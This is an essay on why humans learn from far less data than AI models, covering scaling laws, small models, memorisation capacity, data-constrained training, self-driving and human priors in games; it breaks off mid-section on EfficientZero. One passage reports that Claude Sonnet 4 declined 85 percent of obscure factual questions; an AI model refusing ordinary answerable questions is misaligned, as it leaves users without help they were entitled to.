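Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular tests. The finding fits Byrnes's guess that human-level AI could run on one such card, but it isn't evidence for his guess that one card would also be enough for training, since companies train these small models in data centres.

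### What developers give up to make a model smaller

The simplest way to get a better small model is to train it for much longer than is compute-optimal. A company pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, so the extra training can be worth the cost. Solving the Chinchilla formula for N shows how much data this takes. The table uses the 2024 constants and holds the loss at Chinchilla's.

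| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 |
| 15 trillion | 20.4 billion | 3 |
| 100 trillion | 14.5 billion | 15 |
| Unlimited | 10.7 billion | Unlimited |

Training on about eleven times as much text allows the network to be less than a third of its size, but using nearly seven times more text again reduces the size by only another 29 percent. Below 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of text can make up for the network's smaller size.

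Real models have nonetheless gone below that limit. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored about 67 percent on the MMLU exam, almost the same as Chinchilla. The comparison is loose because the limit is based on loss rather than exam scores, but it suggests that the training text improved in quality as well as quantity.

Microsoft's phi-1, from 2023, is the clearest case of better text reducing both the size of the network and the amount of data it needs. It had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens of filtered code and programming textbooks. It solved 51 percent of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 34 percent for StarCoder, which had 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. But GPT-3.5 generated the textbooks and GPT-4 helped select the code, so phi-1 was not sample-efficient if we count the data used to train those models.

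*TinyStories*, by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li (2023), used a teacher in the same way. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old knows, and networks with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from them to write fluent stories. Text written by models is now a major part of some training sets. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes producing about 10 trillion tokens of it for a family of six models, four of which share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

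In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities. If a sentence begins "She poured the tea into a", the original text gives only the next word, perhaps "cup". The larger model's probabilities can also show that "mug" was nearly as likely and "sieve" was much less likely. Each token then carries more information, so the small model needs fewer tokens, but the larger model has to be trained first.

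Distillation doesn't reliably increase a model's ability per parameter, either. Xiao and colleagues compared several distilled or pruned models (pruning removes the parts of a network that seem least useful) with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma-2-9B had more ability per parameter than its larger model. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers didn't train the others for long enough after shrinking them.

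Sparse expert layers save computation rather than parameters. Such a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to just a few of them. MiniCPM5 uses 2.77 of its 15 billion parameters for any one token, but a phone must still store all 15 billion. Xing reports that a sparse model with 36 billion parameters nearly matched an ordinary one with 32 billion on the same data, while using a seventh as many parameters per token. The sparse model was still slightly less parameter-efficient if we count every parameter.

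Apart from sparse layers, most of the improvement in small models has come from giving them more text or a larger teacher. The 2020 scaling experiments described in *Agentic Large Language Models* suggest that a developer who wanted to use as little text as possible would make the network larger instead. A small network like Qwen3 14B is therefore the wrong place to look for human-like learning, even if it does well on exams.

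### How many facts fit in a parameter

The facts a network has to store limit how small it can be, because an arbitrary fact can't be worked out from anything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If it could be any of about 500 years, a network needs about 9 bits to store it, whatever its design.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this capacity in 2024 by training networks of GPT-2's design on biographies of invented people. Each person had six random facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers knew exactly how much information each one held. A birth city drawn from a list of 200, for example, holds 7.6 bits. They used each network's loss on these facts to calculate how many bits it had learned.

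When the training text repeated each fact about 1,000 times, networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. A developer can therefore store the same facts in half as many parameters by repeating each fact 1,000 times instead of 100.

In 2025 John Morris and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training hundreds of transformers on random strings of tokens. Such strings have no pattern, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits each trained network saved in describing its training data. As they added more strings, this saving rose and then levelled off at the network's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

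The two experiments measured different things. The networks trained on biographies also had to learn the wording of the sentences and connect each fact with a name, but only the facts counted towards their score. With random strings, everything the network memorised counted. The higher figure is probably closer to a network's total storage, and the lower one to how much usable knowledge it can hold.

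Landauer estimated that a person remembers 10^9 bits over a lifetime, which would fit into 500 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A frontier model with 5 trillion parameters could hold ten thousand times as much. This suggests that much of a large model's size is used to store facts beyond what any one person knows. It doesn't mean that 500 million parameters could replace a person, because Landauer left out most skills.

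Li tested whether newer networks have become better at storing facts, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as when a little-known bridge opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the densing law would imply 1.29. Over a similar period, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science reasoning.

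Sparse models fit the same pattern. Their total parameter count predicted factual knowledge better than the number of parameters used for each token. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised scores by about 2 points on average, but didn't raise them on the most obscure questions.

Li concludes that the densing law holds for reasoning but not for facts, because facts can't be compressed. But the flat trend could have other causes. Developers increasingly filter out obscure web pages and train on more code and mathematics, so newer models may lack obscure facts because those facts rarely appear in their training data. Li also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and some newer models refuse far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 percent of the questions at the fifth level, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor.

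### Reasoning without the facts

If facts take up most of a network's capacity, a network that looked them up instead could be much smaller. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed such a network in June 2025 and called it a "cognitive core". It would have a few billion parameters, store as little encyclopaedic knowledge as possible, and use tools to find whatever it didn't know. In an interview with Patel that October, he guessed that a billion parameters might be enough in about twenty years. Karpathy thinks today's models are so large partly because they use much of their capacity to memorise internet text, most of which is rubbish.

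Li's results support the idea that a network can reason with fewer parameters but can't store the same facts with fewer. But reasoning requires some knowledge of what to look up. A lawyer who had never heard of limitation periods would not think to check whether one had expired. Larger models also seem to reason better. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems, which require few facts. The larger models solved harder problems, though each added parameter helped less than the one before.

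The smallest networks to do well on ARC, a well-known reasoning test, have far fewer parameters than Karpathy's billion. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published one such network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters in two layers. The network starts with a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it reuses the same two layers to update the notes several times and then the answer.

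The tiny network solved 45 percent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC and 8 percent in the harder second version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, solved 37 and 5 percent. Large models have since scored far higher than either, and people average about 64 percent on the same first-version puzzles.

The network also can't do anything else. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it only on ARC and similar puzzles, about a thousand of them, each in up to a thousand recoloured, rotated or reflected versions. The training data included the example grids from the test puzzles, though not the answers. A person solves a new puzzle from two or three examples without any such training, but brings years of experience with shapes, symmetry and counting. Seven million parameters are therefore enough for one narrow skill, which is different from the general ability that people use to solve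 the puzzles.

The network saves parameters mainly by repeating its calculations, much as Stable Diffusion does. It reuses two layers instead of having dozens, but this requires more computation for every answer.

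## Whether larger networks can learn from human amounts of data

Developers can make up for a network's small size by training it on more data. Brains may instead manage with little data because they are so large. Gwern and Knoche both defend versions of this idea. Knoche argues that a lifetime limits how much an animal can experience, whereas evolution could keep adding synapses as long as the animal found enough food to run them.

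Larger artificial networks learn more from each token, a pattern that *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes as nearly universal. Developers still don't make every network as large as their hardware allows, because a larger network needs more computation for each token. A smaller network can train on far more text with the same total computation and eventually outperform the larger one.

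The Chinchilla formula summarises the pattern across the hundreds of networks that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. The table shows how much text a network needs to reach a loss of 2.2, calculated with the formula's 2024 constants.

| Parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 610 billion |
| 7 billion | 95 billion |
| 70 billion | 31 billion |
| 700 billion | 22 billion |
| Unlimited | 16 billion |

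Increasing a network from 2 to 7 billion parameters cuts the text it needs by more than four-fifths, but going from 70 billion to infinitely many cuts it by only about half. The advantage of size looked greater in the scaling laws of 2020, which, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, were biased towards larger networks because they relied on the early part of training runs.

### What the scaling law allows

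In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the formula to argue that size can't explain human sample efficiency. Patel estimates that adding any number of parameters to a compute-optimal network would reduce the text needed to reach the same loss by at most a factor of about ten, and the formula gives the exact figure.

At the compute-optimal point, no small exchange of parameters for text can lower the loss. Making the network 1 percent larger reduces the size penalty, A/N^α, by α percent. Cutting the text by 1 percent to pay for this raises the data penalty, B/D^β, by β percent. The two changes must cancel, so

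αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and together they come to 1 + β/α times the data penalty. If the network becomes infinitely large, the size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow by that factor before the loss gets any worse. The text needed falls to

D′ = D × (1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

The same reasoning with infinite data and a shrinking network gives

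N′ = N × (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

The savings depend only on the exponents, so they are the same for small and large budgets. The table compares the original fit with one by Besiroglu and colleagues and a third from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which uses 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs.

| Fit | α | β | Data saving with infinite parameters | Size saving with infinite data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
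| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times | 10.1 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times | 6.8 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 6.2 times | 5.0 times |

The savings are small because the two penalties are about equal at the optimum, so removing one only lets the other double without raising the loss. If the exponents were equal, the data saving would be 2^(1/β), which reaches a thousand only when β is about 0.1, and no fit gives a β near that. Patel is therefore right that different constants wouldn't change the conclusion. Patel estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than these models, and making the models infinitely large accounts for less than a factor of ten.

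Patel's figure applies only to compute-optimal networks. Alibaba trained Qwen3 14B on 36 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal for its size. By the 2024 constants, an infinitely large network could match its loss with about 160 billion tokens, less than 1/200 as many. That is still 1,600 times the 100 million words a 13-year-old has heard.

With only 100 million tokens, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of about 4.3. It would typically give the correct next token a probability of about one in 73, compared with one in seven for Chinchilla. By this formula, a brain-sized transformer would learn very little from a childhood's worth of text.

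The calculation holds loss fixed, which is a weakness whatever the constants are. People probably don't reach a low loss, since even GPT-2 seems to beat them at predicting the next token. The formula doesn't measure the practical competence that people gain from little data.

### Gwern's reply

On LessWrong, a commenter raised Patel's calculation with Gwern, who replied that the Chinchilla law has no bearing on the best possible sample efficiency. Hoffmann's team trained older transformers in the standard way on ordinary text, and they were trying to save computation rather than data. Gwern compared Patel's argument to using the 2020 scaling curves for recurrent networks, an older design, to conclude that today's best models are impossible. The commenter answered that Patel had claimed only that closing the gap would take new research, not that it was impossible.

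The formula is hard to trust this far from the runs it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grew. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that the formula fitted badly, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of the larger networks in that group had losses up to 70 percent higher than others trained with similar compute. A child's brain gets far fewer than 0.4 words per synapse, so the argument uses the formula where it is least reliable. But those larger networks did worse than the formula predicts, which suggests that ordinary training makes poor use of a network that is much too large for its data.

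Gwern proposes changing the training. The proposal builds on an effect called grokking, which researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network soon memorises every answer in its training set but fails almost completely on new problems. If training continues long enough, the network may start to solve the new problems too, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general method. Regularisation, any technique that discourages a network from memorising, makes this more likely. The most common kind is weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step.

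Gwern suspects that a brain works like a grokking network. Its extra parameters give it many routes from a memorised solution to a general one, and it learns in large steps that keep it from settling on the first solution it finds. Such a learner would forget most details and do badly on many tests for a long time, as children do, but would then generalise unusually well. Gwern thinks sleep might act as a kind of weight decay.

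To imitate this, a developer would train a dense network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on roughly the amount of text in the BabyLM challenge. The developer would filter the text for variety and repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Once the network had found general methods, the developer could prune it to a practical size. One argument for using so many parameters comes from a theoretical result about how many a network needs to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause it to make errors. By that estimate, image networks are at least a hundred times too small.

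The computation would be surprisingly manageable. One pass of a 100-trillion-parameter network over 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, a tenth of what was used to train Chinchilla, and a thousand passes would take about a hundred times Chinchilla's total. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone would take up 200 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 1,400 Nvidia H200 chips, and training takes several times more. According to Gwern, almost nobody has studied language models above 10 trillion parameters, and the 100-trillion-parameter networks that have run on computer clusters used only a small fraction of their parameters for each input.

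Gwern suggests running cheaper tests first. One is to train small networks on arithmetic and measure their performance on only the hardest 0.1 percent of problems, to see whether the exponent of the scaling law changes. An average over all problems would hide the effect, because a network can score well by memorising many easy answers without learning arithmetic.

Several LessWrong readers were unconvinced. One argued that a network improves smoothly if its regularisation is set correctly, so it doesn't need to be massively oversized or to memorise before it generalises. Another agreed that the improvement is smooth but pointed out that this doesn't settle whether extra size helps. The commenter who had raised Patel's calculation added that size doesn't explain why models also seem to have poor marginal sample efficiency. A fourth reader thought the essay reflected the state of the field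 in 2024, since its main arguments relied on older models and papers.

Others disputed Gwern's hope that better generalisation would also make AI safer. They argued that overfitting matters less than developers' inability to predict what goals a training set-up will produce, and that a more capable learner could make those goals harder to predict.

### Experiments with limited text

No one has trained the network Gwern describes, but several groups have tested how much more a network can learn from a fixed amount of text.

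Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks on repeated text. A network of 8.7 billion parameters that went over 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Four passes thus saved nearly three-quarters of the text at no extra cost in parameters or computation. Further passes helped less. The researchers modelled the amount of fresh text that the repeated text was worth as

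D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. However often the network repeats the text, D′ can't exceed 16 times U.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that a network needs to be larger to make full use of scarce text. For 100 million tokens, a compute-optimal network making a single pass would have about 7 million parameters. The best results came with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes, which they estimated took around 7,000 times the computation. Beyond that, more parameters or passes made the loss rise again, though they expected regularization to prevent this.

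Without such a change, networks reach the limit early. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) varied the size of the network and the number of passes but kept the rest of the training method fixed. A second pass was worth nearly as much as fresh text, but about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. According to their fitted curves, the best choice for 500 million tokens is a network with only 164 million parameters, trained for about five passes. This suggests that, with ordinary training, a huge network would learn less from a small text than a modest-sized network would.

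In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) also adjusted the regularization. They used 200 million tokens of web text. Under standard training, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, the larger network did better than the smaller one. This single network needed 2.1 times less text than the best network trained the standard way.

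Their results are less favourable to the idea that brain-like size is the key. With N in billions, they fitted the loss as

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The exponent is three times Chinchilla's, so loss falls faster as networks grow and approaches its limit at a smaller size. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is within 0.04 of what an infinitely large network would achieve. If the curve holds, a single network the size of a brain would have only slightly lower loss than one a hundred thousand times smaller.

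Ensembles did better. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. One explanation for their advantage is that text contains several clues to what comes next, and each network learns to rely on different ones. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, 7 billion in all, cut the text needed by a factor of 3.75. Extrapolating to infinitely many networks of infinite size gave a factor of 5.17.

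The extra parameters mattered mainly during training. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks, then trained a single network of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The single network kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters. This resembles the suggestion that people need more synapses to learn than to store what they have learned. But when Kim and colleagues used just one 300-million-parameter network as the teacher for a new network of the same size, the new network was about as good as the predicted limit for a single infinitely large network. This required extra computation but no large network at any stage.

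They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies trained with repeated passes over this text averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. So at least some of the poor marginal sample efficiency that Patel describes comes from how developers train models, though 4 billion tokens is still a lot of mathematics by human standards.

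The largest saving in data comes from Slowrun, a challenge to reach the lowest possible loss on 100 million tokens of web text, almost exactly the human amount. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used a network of 1.8 billion parameters, 360 times the size that Chinchilla's ratio gives for this much text. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles, much as Gwern proposed, and saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. The final prediction was a weighted average of the copies' predictions.

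By June 2026 this method needed 12.9 times less text than the challenge's baseline. On three multiple-choice tests, mostly of school science and everyday physical knowledge, it needed an average of 16 times less. However, it made 960 passes over the text and so processed 96 billion tokens, about 74 times as many as in a single pass over 12.9 times as much text. Returns were also diminishing, since the method already needed 12 times less text with 256 passes. The best average at that stage used 128 copies of the network, or 230 billion parameters for every prediction.

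These results support Gwern's point that the Chinchilla formula doesn't limit what other kinds of training can achieve. With the 2024 constants, the formula implies that no network, however large, should get below a loss of 4.29 on 100 million tokens, but Mandal and colleagues reached 2.99. The comparison is rough because the texts and tokenizers differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

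Patel's broader claim still holds, because a 13-fold saving in data is tiny next to a 100,000-fold gap. The saving may not grow much with scale. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that loss fell with data at nearly the same rate for all their methods, which implies that the better methods save a constant factor. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, most with four possible answers, the best Slowrun system scored 49 percent. It had read about as much as a 13-year-old has heard but understood far less.

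Other methods get more from each token without relying mainly on size. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden words in any order, so it practices on different gaps each time it sees a sentence. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applied Muennighoff's formula to such models and estimated R* at about 500, compared with about 15 for ordinary transformers. The formula compares each kind of model with itself on fresh text, so these values don't mean that diffusion models need hundreds of times less text than transformers. Diffusion models perform worse at first and overtake transformers only after much more computation.

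Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead creates new text from existing text. The developer searches the training text for pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds the new documents to the training set. In networks of 3 and 6 billion parameters, this gave up to 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. Each further increase in text helps less, so getting 60 percent of that improvement from real text would take much less than 12 times as much. The network doesn't have to be larger, but the search, the second model and the writing all take extra computation.

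*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (November 2026) describes a network of 711 million parameters that passes each input through its layers twice. It learned as much from 233 billion tokens as an ordinary network with almost as many parameters learned from 400 billion, a 1.7-fold saving in data. Each token took about twice as long to process, so reaching that level took roughly 16 percent more training time. Extra computation can evidently replace some data even when the network's size stays nearly the same.

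Byrnes doubts that repeated passes over the same data tell us much about people. People replaying a memory usually pay little attention to their surroundings, so replay partly replaces new experience. Slowrun's figures support this doubt. At 150 words a minute, hearing 100 million tokens of speech 960 times would take about 900 years. A brain that replayed the speech at twenty times normal speed would still need 45 years.

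### Self-driving cars

Driving is an everyday example of a large difference in data between people and networks that size might explain. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla owners have driven 10 billion miles using the company's supervised driving software. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is nearly 7 million hours, compared with a teenager's 20 hours of practice. These totals include driving that the companies may not have used for training, but Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

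Knoche thinks the main constraint is the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with no room for anything else. A brain with 200 trillion synapses is about 6,000 times larger. If driving followed a law like Chinchilla's with the 2024 exponents, the car's size penalty would be about 20 times the brain's. More miles of driving data would reduce only the data penalty, so each generation of hardware would set its own limit on how well the car could drive. Knoche concludes that solving self-driving might require bigger onboard computers as well as more data.

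The memory limit explains why companies keep collecting miles of driving data for a small network, but not why they need so many. Only the network that runs in the car has to be small. A company could train a much larger network in a data centre on a modest amount of driving, then use it to train the small one, as Kim and colleagues did with their ensemble. If size were enough for human-like learning, this approach should already let companies do without most of those miles.

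Byrnes similarly objects that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice after spending the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one could, Byrnes argues, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gives a 60 percent chance that an existing kind of planning algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The algorithm would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer. Nobody has tried this, and two years of driving is still far more than a teenager gets.

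### Why Byrnes thinks brains are not just huge transformers

Byrnes concedes that size is a coherent explanation. If brains were like language models with 100 trillion parameters, that could explain both why people learn from so little data and why AI hasn't yet matched them. Byrnes rejects this explanation mainly because brains differ from transformers in so many other ways.

People keep learning throughout life, while a language model's parameters normally stay the same once its developers release it. Byrnes also thinks the brain relies on model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions, then chooses the ones it expects to turn out well. Such a learner can simulate many actions for each one it takes, which could greatly reduce the data it needs.

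Byrnes also argues that brains don't learn by imitation the way language models do. In pretraining, the network's prediction of the next word is also its output, so learning to predict people's words makes it write like them. A child who hears a word still has to discover which mouth movements produce it, and has to want to say it. Finally, the local circuits of the cortex don't look like the layers of a transformer.

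These differences make it less likely that enlarging a transformer would be enough to make it learn like a human. They don't show which difference lets brains learn from less data, and size may still contribute. A brain could use a better algorithm and still need trillions of synapses to run it. Byrnes would then be right about the algorithm but wrong to expect it to fit on a single graphics card.

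## How prior knowledge changes the comparison

People may also learn from few examples because they already know so much. A count of examples therefore means little without a statement of what the learner knew beforehand. Bayes' theorem can be used to estimate how much prior knowledge reduces the data needed. If a learner gives the correct rule a probability p before seeing any data, it needs roughly log₂(1/p) bits of evidence to become confident of that rule. For a rule that is one of a million equally likely candidates, that is about 20 bits, or 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. A learner that initially gives the rule a one-in-four chance needs only 2 bits, and so a tenth of the data, even if both learners use the same method.

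Many comparisons also mix marginal sample efficiency with sample efficiency from scratch, such as by comparing a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with all the miles a self-driving system has ever learned from. Even comparisons from scratch are flawed, because a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, doesn't start out random.

### Evolution and the genome

People often defend language models by arguing that evolution was our pretraining. On this view, a child's 100 million words only fine-tune a brain that natural selection has already trained over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair comparison would include the experience of all the child's ancestors.

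Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which is one byte for each of the 3 billion base pairs. But there are only four possible base pairs, so each carries 2 bits, and the whole genome carries about 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, compares a similar figure with the smallest Llama 3.1 model, whose 8 billion parameters take up about 12 gigabytes. The brain's synapses could store up to 118 terabytes, about 157,000 times as much as the genome.

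Much of the genome probably does nothing useful. In 2014 Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves about 8 percent of it. That is about 60 megabytes, which must hold instructions for the rest of the body as well as the brain. Genes also can't store a particular language, since a Korean baby adopted by a French family grows up speaking French.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019, but emphasised how much behaviour is innate despite it. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without being taught. Zador argues that the genome stores rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. His group later tried this with artificial networks, using a small network to generate the parameters of a larger one. This compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks could perform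 nearly as well as the trained originals before any training of their own. So a genome doesn't have to store a network parameter by parameter. But even a thousandfold compression would only reduce the brain's 118 terabytes to 118 gigabytes, still far more than a genome can hold.

Patel accepts that evolution supplied something smaller, namely good settings for the learning process and good loss functions. A loss function determines what a learner tries to get better at. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Patel interviewed, considers the loss functions the more important discovery. Hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people may take relatively little genetic information to specify, yet for years they affect which experiences a child learns from. A baby that prefers to look at faces will collect thousands of hours of data about people.

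However, reward signals can make a task learnable without making the learner efficient. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a set for the Atari, a games console of the 1970s and 1980s. This was partly because its designers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play.

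*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) measured how much data a compact bias can save. Lee and colleagues first trained a transformer on patterns from cellular automata, grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every sequence followed a different random rule, so the network had to infer the rule from the earlier part to predict the rest. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, they switched to ordinary text. The network then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch, and its final loss was up to about 0.06 lower. Starting instead with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less.

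The patterns contain no facts or words, and a short program can generate any number of them. A genome could easily hold such a program. Brains may do something similar, since waves of spontaneous activity in the retina help wire the visual system before the eyes see anything. But a 1.6-fold saving explains very little of the gap between people and models. Evolution has had far longer than Lee's team to find good biases, so human biases may save much more, though nobody has measured how much.

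### Hiding what players already know

Experimenters can make a person's prior knowledge useless, even though they can't remove it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this with a simple platform game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). Players had to fetch a key and carry it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, and were told only which keyboard keys to press. The researchers changed how the game looked or how its ladders worked, but kept its layout and goal the same. A different group of 120 people played each main version.

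| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
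| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the cues hidden, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

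To check whether the changes simply made the screen harder for any learner to read, Dubey and colleagues trained a network with a curiosity reward on a smaller version of the game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect the network. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because convolutional networks are built to treat things that look alike as alike.

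Prior knowledge accounted for only part of the gap. In a pilot game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the network about 4 million. Replacing the familiar pictures raised the number people needed to 6,500, which reduced their advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every cue had slowed these players elevenfold, as it did in the main game, they would still have needed less than a hundredth as many key presses as the network. Prior knowledge also explains some of that remaining advantage, because the players still knew that things fall and that games have goals. The researchers also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and found it extremely hard even after playing hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

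The cues that mattered most are also among the first that babies use. Two-month-olds already expect an object to move as a connected whole, while quick recognition of particular objects develops at around 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea that the genome supplies a few general biases and babies learn the rest from experience, although they can also learn something in their first two months.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it happened to find prizes hidden in the empty space.

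### A program with built-in theories

If prior knowledge explains much of the human advantage, a machine with similar knowledge should learn roughly as fast as people. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built such a program, called EMPA, and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021).

EMPA assumes from the start that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that rules determine what happens when two kinds touch, and that certain conditions end the game. It uses Bayes' theorem to find the set of rules that best explains what has happened so far. To learn more, it plans ways to bring together kinds of object it has never seen touch. It then searches for a series of actions that should win, working towards intermediate goals such as picking up a key. With ten kinds of object, more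 than 3.6 × 10^37 games are possible, so identifying the right one takes about 125 bits of evidence if all are equally likely. A few hundred well-chosen actions can supply that much.

The researchers measured efficiency as the share of levels completed, multiplied by levels completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on roughly two-thirds. DDQN, a neural network that started with no knowledge of games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two.

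EMPA's head start was larger than any person's in two ways. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, so it didn't have to learn to recognize objects. It also expressed its theories in a version of the language the games were written in, so it could always represent the correct theory. Tsividis and colleagues add that DDQN was never meant to learn this quickly, and that people usually finish within 1,000 actions, when such networks are still choosing actions at random.

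Knoche's readers disagreed about what EMPA implies for deep learning. One took it as evidence that human sample efficiency comes mostly from prior knowledge, while another objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system. Both have a point, because the right knowledge can close the gap in a small, tidy world, but the experiment doesn't show that a network could acquire that knowledge from the amount of data a human gets. EMPA also needed more than knowledge about objects. It failed on many games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves.

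### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero V2 learns quickly without any such knowledge of games. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) started it from a random network for each of 26 Atari games and gave it 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. It uses model-based reinforcement learning, the kind that Byrnes attributes to the brain, and tries out several moves in its learned model of the game before each action.

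The usual way to compare scores across games is

(program's score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score)

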